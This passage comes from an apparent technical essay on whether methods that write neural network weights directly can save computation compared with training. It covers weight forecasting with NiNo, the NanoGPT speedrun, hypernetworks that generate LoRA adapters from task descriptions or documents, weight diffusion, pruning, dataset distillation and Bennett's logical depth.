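*Accelerating Training with Neuron Interaction and Nowcasting Networks* (Knyazev, Moudgil et al., 2024) improved on this with a forecaster called NiNo. Adam trains the network for 1,000 steps, saving the weights every 200. NiNo takes the last five saved versions as input and predicts the weights at a later point in training. Adam then continues from the predicted weights for another 1,000 steps, and the cycle repeats. NiNo predicts far ahead early in training and less far later, when the weights change more slowly.

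Earlier forecasters predicted each weight separately. NiNo represents the network as a graph of neurons connected by weights, so its forecast for one weight can depend on the weights around it. To train NiNo, Knyazev and colleagues trained 1,000 small networks with Adam and saved about 1.6 million intermediate versions. NiNo learned to predict later versions from earlier ones, which is simpler than meta-training because the correct predictions are already known.

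They measured how many fewer steps each method needed to reach the performance of tuned Adam. These are averages over nine tasks, with networks of 14,000 to 3.4 million weights:

| Method | Steps saved |
|---|---|
| Straight line through the last five versions | 27.3% |
| Original Weight Nowcaster Network | 26.5% |
| Improved Weight Nowcaster Network | 39.8% |
| NiNo | 48.9% |

A straight-line forecast of the weights, which needs no preparation, gives more than half of NiNo's saving. NiNo's saving also shrank in larger language models, to about 40 percent with 7 million weights and 15 percent with 29 million. It was about 30 percent for a model with a different design and 111 million weights, but that model has the same number of layers and the same width as the 29-million-weight model, and most of its extra weights are in the tables for a larger vocabulary.

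The baseline in these tests was also easier to beat than usual. Knyazev and colleagues tuned Adam's learning rate for each task but kept it constant during training. Developers normally lower it towards the end, as Moudgil's and Huang's teams did, and lowering it may bring some of the same benefit as a forecast.

### Why training has to resume

After each jump, NiNo needs five new saved versions of the weights, because the old ones follow a path that the network has left. Its inputs don't include the data or the loss, so it can't detect whether it has overshot. Adam computes the gradient at the new weights, corrects errors and produces the next five versions. Late in training, the jumps of the older forecasters caused large spikes in the loss.

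More frequent forecasts don't necessarily save more steps. With three saved versions of the weights instead of five, NiNo could forecast every 600 steps, but the average saving fell from 48.9 to 29.8 percent. Knyazev and colleagues suggest that a shorter history doesn't show the trend clearly enough.

Forecasts mostly reuse gradients that training has already computed. With plain gradient descent, the change in a weight divided by the learning rate gives the size of the gradient, so a step from 1 to 1.8 with a learning rate of 0.05 means the gradient was −16. With Adam the relation is less direct, but the saved weights still reflect the combined effect of many gradients. NiNo skips steps but is still consistent with the intermediate repetition claim, because it relies on a record of the optimisation so far.

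*Less is More* (2025) makes the stronger claim that a single-layer forecaster can largely remove the need for further training by predicting the whole path of the weights. Even this forecaster needs the early part of the path, which comes from ordinary training, and it isn't clear how often the rest is predictable. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) points out that earlier work on forecasting hasn't systematically studied which parts of a model follow regular paths, or how this changes with the optimizer and the stage of training.

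Predicting how well a network will perform is easier than predicting its weights and can also save computation. *Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training* (2026) forecasts the accuracy of many networks during training and uses these forecasts to decide which runs to continue. This reduces the computation used on bad runs, but the good runs still require every training step.

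### Faster training by hand

Meanwhile, people have made ordinary training much faster. In early 2024, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published code that trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights in the equivalent of 45 minutes on eight H100 processors. His code became the starting point for the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to reach the same loss on the same hardware as fast as possible. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the record fell to 3 minutes by January 2025, stayed near that until July, and then fell to 2 minutes and 20 seconds over about three months.

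That is a 19-fold reduction in training time, far more than the difference between Celo2 and well-tuned hand-designed optimizers. Muon was one of the improvements, but contestants also changed the network's design, used lower precision for some calculations and limited attention to fewer preceding tokens early in training. Lower precision saves time without reducing the number of operations, so FLOP may have fallen by a different factor.

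Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, notes that the contest misses effects that appear only at larger scales, and that some of the gains come from exploiting the benchmark. But costs have also fallen for a larger version of GPT-2. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's estimate that training it cost about $43,000 in 2019, while a model that scores slightly higher on a set of 22 tests now costs about $73 to train. Part of this roughly 600-fold fall over seven years comes from better chips.

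AI agents now work on the speedrun too. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes an experiment in which Codex and Claude Code spent two weeks on a version of the contest scored by the number of training steps. They could change the optimizer, its schedules, the starting weights and a few other settings, but not the network's design. After about 10,000 runs and 14,000 GPU-hours, their best result was 2,930 steps, 2 percent fewer than the human record of 2,990. That reduction could save more computation than the search used only if it carried over to much larger runs or to many more runs.

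### What happens to the cost claim

These results make it harder to say how much computation training needs, because the fair comparison described in the first section is with the training run that uses the least computation, and that run changes as training improves. Suppose that in early 2024 an editor had found a way to write GPT-2's weights in 4.5 minutes, a tenth of the time that Karpathy's code took on the same processors. This would have seemed to clearly refute the claim that editing takes as much computation as training, but a year later ordinary training took 3 minutes.

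Learned optimizers can't by themselves refute the claim that finding better weights takes as much computation as training, because using one is still training. If Celo2 or a successor becomes clearly better than Muon, training will take less computation, and other methods of editing weights will have to use even less to refute the claim. Forecasts of future weights are more likely to refute it, since NiNo edits the weights by jumping to its forecast, which replaces hundreds of training steps or more. On small networks, this saved about half the steps compared with Adam at a constant learning rate, and NiNo's own running time was negligible. This result weakens the claim if halving the computation counts as a substantial saving, but it isn't evidence that editing weights could save 99 percent.

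The feedback claim still holds almost entirely, because learned optimizers measure the loss on new data at every step, and a run with NiNo does so at every step except the jumps. *Iterative Amortized Inference* (Mittal, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) points out that gradients give an optimizer direct access to the loss of the task at hand but may carry less information about the task than the examples do. A network that takes the examples as input could in principle output the weights in one pass, with no optimization steps.

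## Networks that output weights

A hypernetwork is a network that outputs the weights of another network, or a change to them. Its input can be an architecture, a description of a task, or a document the other network should know. Producing the weights takes one forward pass, without computing gradients or testing the result. But training the hypernetwork itself takes a great many gradient steps.

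### Training through another network's loss

Suppose the one-weight network from the first section must perform a family of tasks, where task t is to multiply the input by t. A hypernetwork with a single weight φ takes t as its input and outputs the weight θ = φt. For t = 3, the input 2 should give the output 6, so the loss is (2θ − 6)², as before. At φ = 0.5, the hypernetwork outputs θ = 1.5, the target network outputs 3, and the loss is 9.

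The gradient for θ is 4(2θ − 6), or −12. Ordinary training would now change θ, but here θ is 3φ, so training changes φ instead. The gradient for φ is −12 × 3 = −36, and a step with a learning rate of 0.01 raises φ to 0.86. Steps on other tasks also move φ towards 1. Once φ reaches 1, the hypernetwork outputs the right weight for t = 7 even if it was never trained on that task. But if someone uses 7 to mean "divide by 7", it will still output 7.

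Khan, Ramji and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Predict Distributions over Weight Updates for Test-Time Adaptation*, write the same procedure for language models as minimising the average of:

−log p(y | x; θ + H(x))

Here θ stands for the language model's weights, H(x) is the change to those weights that the hypernetwork produces for input x, and y is the correct answer. The gradient passes back through the language model and the weight change to the hypernetwork, and training updates only the hypernetwork. Once trained, the hypernetwork needs no gradient to produce a weight change, unlike a learned optimizer or MEND (in the fourth section), which need one at every use.

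Writing out billions of weights would need an enormous output layer, so most hypernetworks for language models output only the thin matrices of a LoRA adapter. In the 4-billion-weight model Qwen3 4B, a feedforward matrix has 24.9 million entries. A LoRA adapter of rank 16, whose thin matrices are 16 numbers wide, represents a change to that matrix with 196,608 entries.

### Whole networks from an architecture

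The word "hypernetwork" comes from a paper by David Ha and colleagues. *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (Augenstein, Ding and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to work on "fast weights" in 1992. The most ambitious early versions predicted every weight of a network from its architecture alone.

In 2021, Boris Knyazev and his colleagues introduced GHN-2, a graph hypernetwork. It represents an architecture as a graph whose nodes are operations, such as convolutions, and whose connections show where data flows. The hypernetwork passes information along these connections, then outputs weights for each node. They trained it on a collection of a million architectures, using the loss that networks with its predicted weights had on images.

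GHN-2 could then predict all 24 million weights of ResNet-50, an architecture outside its training collection, in under a second. With those weights, ResNet-50 classified about 60 percent of images correctly on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. Random guessing would get 10 percent right, and ordinary training gives more than 90 percent. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, some networks with predicted weights had the right answer among their top five guesses almost 50 percent of the time, compared with more than 90 percent for an ordinarily trained ResNet-50.

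A larger successor, GHN-3, followed in 2023. Knyazev and his colleagues used its predictions mainly as starting points for ordinary training, and a range of ImageNet networks learned faster from them than from random weights. Like the forecasts in the previous section, this saves some early training steps, but the rest still require gradient descent. The method also needs a new hypernetwork for each new dataset, because only the architecture varies in the hypernetwork's input.

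### From a task description to an adapter

Text-to-LoRA, which Rujikorn Charakorn and colleagues at Sakana AI introduced in 2025, leaves the architecture fixed and varies the task. A user writes a short description of the task, such as "solve school maths problems step by step", and a text encoder turns it into a list of numbers. A small feedforward network takes this list, with labels for the layer and the type of weight matrix, and outputs the adapter's two thin matrices for that place in the language model. The same network is used for every layer, but it produces each part of the adapter separately.

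Charakorn's team trained Text-to-LoRA in two ways, one of which was to reproduce adapters that ordinary fine-tuning had already made. With nine such adapters, the copies performed about as well as the originals, so the hypernetwork worked as compressed storage for them. It did not work for tasks whose adapters it had not been trained to reproduce.

One likely reason is that many pairs of thin matrices describe the same change. With single numbers instead of matrices, 2 × 3 and (−2) × (−3) both give 6, but a network that learns to output the average of the two pairs gives 0 × 0 = 0. Adapters for two similar tasks can therefore look unrelated, and a generator that copies their numbers learns little about what the tasks have in common.

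The other way was to train through the language model's loss on several hundred tasks. This avoids the problem because any pair with the right product gets the same loss. This version did help with new tasks. On average its adapters beat a single adapter trained on all the tasks together, although adapters fine-tuned on each new task's own data were better.

*LatentSkill* (2026) includes an independent comparison on ALFWorld, a text game in which the model carries out household chores. The inputs are "skills", written instructions for a type of chore. All the trained methods used the same recorded examples of successful play by OpenAI's o3. The table gives the percentage of games that Qwen3 8B completed:

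| Method | Seen games | Unseen games |
|---|---|---|
| No skill | 43.6 | 47.0 |
| Skill in the prompt | 52.9 | 56.0 |
| One fine-tuned adapter per skill | 45.7 | 50.0 |
| Full fine-tuning, with the skill in the prompt | 53.6 | 51.5 |
| Text-to-LoRA | 50.7 | 47.8 |
| SHINE | 59.3 | 61.2 |
| LatentSkill | 74.3 | 69.4 |

Text-to-LoRA did about as well as fine-tuning an adapter for each skill, and slightly worse than putting the skill in the prompt. SHINE, a generator described below, beat all of these. But fine-tuning had only 237 recorded ALFWorld games to learn from, about 47 for each of five skills, and it hardly improved the model. The Text-to-LoRA generator was also at a disadvantage because it had only eight skill descriptions to learn from, five from ALFWorld and three from a search task.

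*LatentSkill* uses SHINE's architecture but first trains the generator on about 171,000 skill documents from GitHub. Its lead of 15.0 and 8.2 points over SHINE suggests that training on similar texts first helps a lot. The unseen games contain the same six types of chore as the seen ones, so they don't test whether a generator can handle a new type of task.

### From a document to an adapter

Doc-to-LoRA, a 2026 method from Charakorn's group, converts a document into an adapter meant to let a language model answer questions about the document without having it in the prompt. The language model processes the document once. At each layer, a small network condenses the resulting activations, however many there are, into a fixed number of slots, and an output layer turns these into the adapter. The original version changes only the second feedforward matrix in each layer, the kind of matrix that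 ROME edits.

Each training example for Doc-to-LoRA consists of a document, a question and an answer. The unchanged language model gets all three and, at each point in the answer, produces a probability for every possible next token. A second copy gets only the question and the answer, plus the adapter that the generator made from the document. Training adjusts the generator to bring the second copy's probabilities closer to the first's. This method, called context distillation, can also be used to fine-tune an adapter directly, but then every new document needs its own training run.

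SHINE, introduced by Yewei Liu and colleagues in 2026, adds extra "memory" tokens to the document, and a trained adapter helps the language model gather information in them. Another network exchanges information between the memories at different layers. SHINE then splits that network's output into pieces and uses them directly as the weights of the new adapter.

Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Encode Once, Answer Many*, retrained both methods to compare them with their own generator, CLIK. In CLIK, each piece of the adapter can draw on the whole document and on the other pieces while the generator computes it. All three generators produced adapters of the same size for Qwen3 4B. Their training data was 9.67 million web passages, with five questions and answers per passage that Qwen had written. The F1 scores in the table are averages over six sets of questions, and the next two columns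 are percentages of correct answers:

| Source of the passage | F1 | Invented facts | Facts that contradict common knowledge | Time to process 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.8 | 1.3 | 0.0 | none |
| Prompt | 50.4 | 91.4 | 84.7 | 182 ms |
| Doc-to-LoRA adapter | 13.6 | 44.9 | 37.9 | 282 ms |
| SHINE adapter | 21.2 | 54.6 | 39.0 | 259 ms |
| CLIK adapter | 30.0 | 67.4 | 56.1 | 427 ms |

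F1 measures how well the words of an answer match a short reference answer, so it penalises long answers. This explains how Doc-to-LoRA could score lower than a model with no passage. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, Doc-to-LoRA's answers contained 79 percent of the reference words, but only 20 percent of the words in those answers were in the reference. The invented facts are a better test because a model can only get them from the passage. Doc-to-LoRA got 45 percent of them right, so its adapters do carry specific information, but a model with the passage in its prompt got twice as many right.

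This comparison comes from the developers of a rival method, who changed the baselines' training data and adapter sizes, so the original versions could do better or worse than the ones tested. Training CLIK also took 39,100 GPU-hours, about three times as many as Doc-to-LoRA (13,000) or SHINE (13,600). Enlarging Doc-to-LoRA to CLIK's size raised Doc-to-LoRA's average F1 by only 0.1, so size alone doesn't explain CLIK's lead. Coordination between the parts of the adapter seems to matter more. When Zhong and colleagues stopped the parts from exchanging information, CLIK's average F1 fell from 30.0 to 11.4.

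Making an adapter also takes longer than processing the passage with the model. After that, a new question gets its first token in about 3.5 milliseconds with an adapter and 3.7 with a stored copy of the model's computation on the prompt. The main saving is in memory, since an adapter takes 40.5 mebibytes and the stored copy takes 288. A server handling 32 passages at once produces 8,300 tokens per second with adapters and 5,200 with stored copies. For passages shorter than about 288 tokens, the stored copy is smaller than the adapter.

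Zhong and colleagues didn't fine-tune a separate adapter for each passage, so their results don't show how much accuracy a generator loses by skipping the optimisation.

### What a larger generator gains

Generators might become much more accurate as they grow. Dhankhar, Baha and Saparov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for HyperNetwork-Based Knowledge Injection in Large Language Models*, tested this with hypernetworks of 167 million to 2.8 billion weights. They built questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and fitted the final loss L with a power law:

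L = a · xᵇ

Here x is whatever they varied, and a more negative exponent b means the loss falls faster as x grows. They tested on familiar domains and on three domains kept out of training: philosophy, linguistics and civil engineering.

| What grows | Familiar domains | New domains | New domains, reworded | New domains, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernetwork width | −0.096 | −0.100 | −0.036 | −0.075 |
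| Hypernetwork depth | −0.088 | −0.096 | −0.042 | −0.063 |
| Facts per input | −0.080 | −0.077 | −0.028 | −0.077 |
| Target model, with hypernetwork | −0.226 | −0.184 | −0.107 | −0.171 |
| Target model, with LoRA fine-tuning | −0.250 | −0.151 | −0.083 | −0.119 |
| Target model, with full fine-tuning | −0.249 | −0.183 | −0.069 | −0.101 |

Doubling the hypernetwork's width lowers the loss on familiar domains by about 6 percent. Halving the loss would require a hypernetwork more than 1,000 times as wide. Doubling the size of the target model lowers the loss by about 14 percent, so extra computation helps more when it is used to enlarge the target model.

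Dhankhar and colleagues stress that the hypernetwork has the steepest exponents on all three tests in new domains, and they conclude that its advantage over fine-tuning there grows as the target model gets larger. But an exponent measures only how fast the loss falls, so a method with a steeper exponent can still have a higher loss. On familiar domains, their fitted formulas give a 7-billion-weight model a loss of about 0.43 with a hypernetwork, 0.38 with LoRA fine-tuning and 0.32 with full fine-tuning. On new domains with unchanged wording, full fine-tuning's exponent, which was fitted to only four model sizes, is nearly the same as the hypernetwork's (−0.183 against −0.184).

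The paper is also unclear about what the hypernetwork receives during testing. It states that neither the hypernetwork nor the fine-tuned models can access the collection of facts then, but elsewhere it describes the adapters as depending on facts supplied at inference time. The test facts are absent from the training data, so a hypernetwork that receives the relevant fact with each question has an obvious advantage over a fine-tuned model that doesn't. If the hypernetwork receives no facts, the test mostly measures how well the target model recalls what it learned in pretraining.

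Size is also a practical problem. The largest generators in these experiments had more weights than the 1.5-billion-weight model they adapted. Dhankhar and colleagues tested target models of up to 14 billion weights and left open whether the trends continue at 70 billion or more.

### Generators trained on finished weights

The generators above learn from a loss on data. Others learn from a collection of trained networks, as an image generator learns from pictures. Many use diffusion. Training adds random noise to the collected networks' weights and teaches the generator to remove it. To generate new weights, the generator starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time.

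Large networks are hard to handle as a single list of numbers, so recurrent diffusion (Kai Wang and colleagues, 2025) splits each layer's weights into chunks of equal length and labels each chunk with its position. A recurrent network models how the chunks relate to each other, and a diffusion model then generates their values. The method can generate image networks with up to about 200 million weights, and Wang's team reports that these perform about as well as ordinarily trained ones.

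A generated network that performs as well as those in the training collection may be a copy of one of them. In 2025, Boya Zeng and colleagues tested four weight generators for copying in *Generative Modeling of Weights*. Zeng had helped to develop one of the four, a forerunner of recurrent diffusion. The team found that the generators mostly produced copies of networks in the training collection or, at best, simple blends of them. Adding noise to a network from the collection, or averaging several, was at least as good at producing networks that were both different and accurate. Changes that reduce copying in image generators didn't help much.

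A network that outputs weights is not useful if it only copies networks from its training collection, because anyone who has the collection can load one from disk with almost no computation. Image generators differ because another picture of a cat can be useful even if it resembles earlier ones.

Supporters of these methods have two answers. The first is that recurrent diffusion can generate working weights for tasks that were not in its training collection. In that experiment, every task divided the same ten categories of image into two groups, so the new tasks closely resembled the old ones. The second answer is theoretical. In *Position*, Wang, Wang and Wang (2026), one of whom is the Kai Wang who led the work on recurrent diffusion, argue that good weights lie in thin, structured regions whose shape a generator could learn. If they are right, generators could in principle go beyond their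 examples, but that wouldn't change what Zeng's team found when it tested whether four existing generators did.

Wang and colleagues describe generating adapters as the most mature area and generating whole networks with 10 to 200 million weights as increasingly competitive. Predicting weights for unseen architectures and generating all the weights of a frontier model are still open problems.

### How many uses pay for the preparation

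Let C_prepare be the computation for training a generator, C_generate the computation for one use of it and C_finetune the computation for one fine-tuning run. Each use saves C_finetune − C_generate, so the number of uses that pays for the preparation is:

n* = C_prepare / (C_finetune − C_generate)

Suppose the preparation takes 10²¹ FLOP, and each use replaces the first section's fine-tuning run of 4.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. A generator similar to CLIK would need roughly 6 × 10¹³ FLOP to turn a 2,000-token document into an adapter for a 7-billion-weight model, which is too little to affect the result. The break-even number of uses, n*, is therefore about 2,400. The average computation per use, including preparation, is about ten times a fine-tuning run after 240 uses and a tenth of one after 24,000.

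The result depends heavily on what the generator replaces. If a well-chosen million tokens would do the job of the ten million in that run, n* rises to about 24,000. It also assumes that every generated adapter is good enough. If only a fraction q of them are, and the rest of the tasks need fine-tuning after all, the formula becomes:

n* = C_prepare / (q · C_finetune − C_generate)

With q = ½, the number doubles to about 4,800, without counting the tests needed to find out which adapters failed.

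The document generators need many more uses to make up for their training, because fine-tuning on one short document is quick. If fine-tuning took one minute on one GPU, Doc-to-LoRA's 13,000 GPU-hours of training would save compute overall only after about 780,000 documents, and CLIK's 39,100 only after about 2.4 million. The one minute is an assumption, and at ten minutes both numbers would be a tenth as large. Putting the document in the prompt needs no preparation, and reading it takes less time than making the adapter, so the case for a generator over prompting depends on the memory and time it saves later.

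Some organisations have that many uses. Augenstein and colleagues, most of them at Google, use a hypernetwork to adapt a phone's language model to its owner's writing. They divide the computation into parts done once for everyone, once per user and once per request. The hypernetwork moves most of the computation into the first part, which runs in a data centre. A phone has too little memory to fine-tune its own model, so the hypernetwork is worthwhile even if it doesn't reduce the total computation.

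In their design, the phone's own language model condenses examples of the user's writing into a list of numbers. For each matrix in the adapter, a small network turns the list into a few coefficients, which set how much of each stored matrix to add to a sum. The few stored matrices are learned beforehand from many users, so generating an adapter only requires choosing how to mix them, which takes little computation. One of Khan and colleagues' designs is even more restricted, since its output is always a weighted average of adapters that someone has already trained.

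Once prepared, a generator produces an adapter without computing a gradient or measuring the result, so each use is a counterexample to the intermediate repetition claim and the feedback claim. Preparing the generator, however, involved huge numbers of gradient computations and measurements. The computation claim is false for the next set of weights and can be false for the total after enough uses, provided the new tasks are similar enough to those used in preparation for the adapters to work.

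### Tasks that the preparation left out

Wen, Chen and colleagues (*vSFT*, 2026) tested the published Doc-to-LoRA generator on tasks that require many actions, including ALFWorld and shopping on a simulated website. They gave it instructions and examples instead of documents, and the adapted model had a success rate near zero. The generator had learned to store facts for later questions, but this didn't carry over to storing how to act. The generator became useful after further training on successful attempts at such tasks.

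There is some evidence of wider transfer. Wen and colleagues took a generator they had trained further on ALFWorld, a text game about housework, and used it to help a model write data files in a required format. This worked better than using the original Doc-to-LoRA generator or putting the same instructions in the prompt, especially on the hardest formats. The two tasks have little in common except that both require following instructions closely, so the generator had apparently learned something about doing that in general.

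Generators also have trouble taking weights as input, which matters a great deal for self-improvement. The document generators don't take the weights they change as input. They learn during training which changes work for one particular model, so a different model needs a new generator. Zhong and colleagues gave CLIK its own previous adapter and one new question and answer, so that it could update the adapter instead of rebuilding it from the full text. The F1 score on SQuAD fell from 46.3 to 25.2. They hadn't trained CLIK to read adapters, so this doesn't show that a generator can't learn to, but CLIK is still far from a system that can read a network's weights and write better ones.

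### Surpassing the teacher

For recursive self-improvement, a generator would have to produce networks that are more capable than any it learned from. Context distillation isn't designed to do this, because its loss is lowest when the adapted model exactly matches the same model with the document in the prompt. CLIK scored slightly higher than the prompt on some question sets when the model was free to answer at length, for example 24.5 against 22.6 on SQuAD. Zhong and colleagues attribute this mostly to the length and format of the answers and don't claim that CLIK matched the prompt. When short answers were required, the prompt scored higher on all six sets.

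A hypernetwork trained on correct answers does not have this limit. Like ordinary fine-tuning, it can make a model better than whoever wrote the examples, if the examples are better than that writer's average work or if something other than the writer checks them.

Wen and colleagues come closest to showing this. In their method, vSFT, Qwen3 4B attempts a task, and if it fails, a supervisor model writes down what went wrong. The generator turns the supervisor's comments into a new adapter, and Qwen tries again, up to ten times. In the version below, the larger model Qwen-Plus was the supervisor and also produced the generator's training examples, of which Wen and colleagues kept only the successful ones. The comparison is with large models that put comments on their own failures in the prompt and also get up to ten attempts. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed:

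| System | ALFWorld | Shopping |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus | 95.2 | 47.2 |
| Qwen3.8-Max, a stronger model | 99.7 | 59.8 |
| Qwen3 4B with vSFT | 99.7 | 62.0 |

A small model with generated adapters did better than the model that taught and supervised it. Much of this improvement depends on feedback, because each new adapter follows a failed attempt at the same task, and the attempts stop when the environment reports a success. With a single attempt, a version in which Qwen3 4B supervised itself completed only 65 percent of the ALFWorld tasks and 24 percent of the shopping tasks.

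Wen and colleagues also merged the adapters from many tasks into one and tested it on different tasks from the same benchmark. The merged adapter did substantially better than vSFT's usual first attempt, so part of the improvement was not specific to the tasks that produced it. But they compared it only with other vSFT results for the same small model, so it is unclear whether any single set of generated weights was better than the supervisor.

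## Where the information in better weights comes from

Most of the editors discussed so far relied on feedback at some stage, and the rest relied on existing knowledge. The feedback claim is therefore easier to defend as a claim about information than as one about measurement. Better weights contain information about a task, and an editor has to get that information from data, from prior knowledge or by computing it.

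### Data, knowledge and computation

Suppose a company has moved its headquarters to one of 1,024 cities, and the editor has no idea which. Information theory measures this uncertainty as log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, where a bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If the editor guesses, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right, however well it understands the network. ROME could write the right city into the weights, but only if someone supplied its name.

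An editor that knows an algorithm doesn't need data, as the hand-coded adders showed. Their designers had already learned to add, so the information had come from outside earlier.

The rules of a game can provide enough information to find better weights. Suppose two players take turns to remove one, two or three counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A player who faces one, two or three counters can take them all. A player who faces four must leave one, two or three, and loses. A player who faces five, six or seven can leave four and win. The pattern repeats, so the winning move is always to leave a multiple of four. An editor can work this out from the rules and write it into a network without seeing a game played.

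Nobody knows such a short rule for chess, so working out good moves takes far more computation. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength without any human games. It relied heavily on feedback, because it learned from the results of games against itself. But the computer generated those games from the rules, so no information about chess came from anywhere else.

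The same is true of many ordinary tests. A network's weights and a set of questions with answers determine the network's score on those questions. An editor who has both can calculate the score, usually by running the network, though ARC's methods for random networks are another way. The test gives the editor a number they hadn't yet worked out, but no new facts about the world. A better calculation could therefore replace the test, though no calculation could reveal where the company moved.

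### Choosing which weights to keep

Even an edit that only deletes weights can require a lot of information. Pruning sets some of a network's weights to zero so that a computer can skip them, and the list of weights to keep is called a mask. In 2018 Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin found that large networks contain small subnetworks, which they called "lottery tickets", that can match the whole network's accuracy when trained alone from their original starting weights. Finding a lottery ticket's mask before training would save a lot of computation. But Frankle and Carbin's method trains the whole network, removes the smallest weights, resets the rest to their starting values and repeats, so it takes more computation than ordinary training.

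Other researchers have tried to choose the mask before training. Kumar, Luo and Sellke (2024), in *No Free Prune*, cite tests in which the most popular methods barely beat random pruning, and methods that looked at the data did no better than one that ignored it. They explain this with an "effective parameter count":

effective parameters ≈ weights kept + bits of information the mask contains about the data

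If a network has 100 weights and we keep five, there are about 75 million possible masks, so the choice of mask can contain up to 26 bits. A mask chosen without looking at the data contains no information about it, so the effective count is 5. If the choice depends on the data as much as possible, the count is about 5 + 26 = 31.

The theorem in the paper applies to networks that fit their training examples more closely than the noise in the labels should allow, which means that they have memorised some of the noise. For suitable high-dimensional data, Kumar and colleagues proved that:

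steepness ≥ roughly ε · √(nd / effective parameters)

Steepness is the largest change in the network's output per unit of change in its input. There are n examples with d numbers each, and ε is how far the error falls below the noise level. Both formulas leave out constant and logarithmic factors. Cutting the number of effective parameters to a quarter doubles the minimum steepness, so the output may jump sharply between similar inputs. A heavily pruned network can fit noisy data smoothly only if its mask contains a lot of information about that data.

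Kumar and colleagues argue that the theorem would still hold if an editor tested every possible mask on the data and kept the best one, because the search would put information about the data into the mask. The theorem therefore limits only what a mask can achieve without information from the data, and sets no minimum on the computation needed to get that information. Kumar and colleagues suggest that nobody can find lottery tickets without training the full network, but they haven't proved it.

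They also couldn't measure the information in the masks of realistic networks, so they used indirect tests. Networks pruned by Frankle and Carbin's method memorised more noisy examples than networks pruned before training that kept the same number of weights. This fits the explanation, though other differences between the masks could also be responsible. The theorem doesn't cover the pretraining of large language models either, because these models usually see each piece of text only once and don't fit it below the noise level.

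Pruning a trained network is much easier. Simply removing the smallest weights works well, presumably because training has already put the necessary information into the weights. The editor can read it there without looking at the data again.

### Ten images instead of 60,000

Dataset distillation replaces a large set of training examples with a few artificial ones. In *Dataset Distillation* (2018), Wang, Torralba and colleagues replaced the 60,000 training images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with ten artificial ones. Three training steps on these ten images raised a small network's accuracy from 13 to 94 percent, compared with 99 percent after full training.

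For example, the one-weight network from the first section starts with a weight of 1, and the best value is 3. With a learning rate of 0.05, one step on the real example, with input 2 and output 6, moves the weight only to 1.8. An artificial example with input 2 and output 12 gives a gradient of 4(2 − 12) = −40, so one step moves the weight to 3. The artificial example is false, since the right output is 6, and it reaches 3 in one step only from a weight of 1. From a weight of 0, one step on the same example ends at 2.4. Choosing the 12 also required knowing that the best weight was 3.

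The ten MNIST images were also made for one set of starting weights. For random starting weights, Wang and colleagues used 100 images and 30 steps, and reached about 80 percent accuracy on average. On CIFAR-10, 100 images gave 54 percent from fixed starting weights and 37 percent from random ones, compared with about 80 percent after full training. They also proved that, for linear regression with a single training step, artificial examples can give the best weights from every starting point only if there are at least as many examples as weights.

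Gradient descent on the pixels produced the artificial images. Each round trains a network on the current images, measures its loss on real ones, and works backwards through the training steps to find how each pixel should change to reduce that loss. The whole process took one to four hours on up to four graphics processors, while a network this small normally trains in minutes.

Cazenavette, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Dataset Distillation by Matching Training Trajectories*, first train networks on the real data and save their weights along the way. They then adjust the artificial images until a few training steps on them bring a network close to the weights that many steps on real data produced. Researchers are still working on the problem, now often with diffusion models, as in *Disentangled Embedding Optimization for Diffusion-Based Dataset Distillation* (2026). Artificial images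 that work for many networks can save more computation than it took to make them, as a hypernetwork can. But a three-step training run may take so little computation only because someone has already done a much larger optimisation.

### Logical depth

The physicist Charles Bennett proposed logical depth as a measure of how much computation an object's history probably involved. He treats the shortest program that produces an object as its most plausible explanation. Logical depth is, roughly, the running time of that program and of others nearly as short. *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (Bennett, 2012) formally defines an object as d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that produces it in fewer than d steps is compressible by at least s bits.

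A string of a million zeros is shallow, because a short program prints it quickly. A million coin flips are shallow too, because the shortest program just contains the list and prints it. A table of the best moves in every chess position with at most seven pieces is probably deep. A short program can work it out from the rules, but only slowly, and the known fast programs have to store a huge amount of data. The same table for the counter game is shallow, because the multiple-of-four rule produces it quickly.

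Under Bennett's slow-growth law, a fast deterministic process can't turn shallow objects into deep ones, and a fast process that involves chance is unlikely to.

Bennett's work suggests, by inference, that there may be no quick way to write good weights. Given the training data, a fairly short but slow program can reproduce a language model's weights by repeating the training run with the same random choices. A fast program can print the weights, but it has to contain them, which takes 14 gigabytes for 7 billion weights at two bytes each. Nobody knows of a program that is both short and fast. If there isn't one, the weights are deep, in Bennett's sense, relative to the training data, and no simple editor could produce them from that data quickly.

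The weights might not be deep for someone who lacks the data. Wang's ten images take up about 31 kilobytes at four bytes per pixel, while the full set of MNIST training images takes up 47 megabytes. A program that contains the ten images can produce the 94 percent network in three steps. Without the data, that program may be close to the shortest one that produces the network, which would make these weights shallow. Someone who has the data can write a shorter program that recomputes the images, but that program takes an hour or more to run.

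The argument has other weaknesses. Nobody has proved that trained weights are deep, and Bennett notes that proving that any particular object is deep takes exponential effort. Like irreducibility, depth is a property of the exact weights from one training run, and other weights that work just as well may be shallow.

The law also allows a fast editor if the editor is deep. Bennett's example is a flask of sterile nutrient, which won't quickly turn into a bacterial culture by itself but will if someone adds a single bacterium. That bacterium is already the product of a very long evolution, and copying a deep object hardly changes its depth. Similarly, anyone can produce excellent weights in seconds by copying a file.

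An editor would have to do more than copy. Bennett calls an object "wise" if it is deep and makes a large and interesting family of other deep objects shallow relative to it. An editor that could quickly write good weights for many new tasks would be wise. The slow-growth law allows such an editor but implies that making one from shallow materials would take a long time. The network that the editor starts from may also already be deep, so the law sets no minimum on the computation needed to improve it.

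### Information that computation creates

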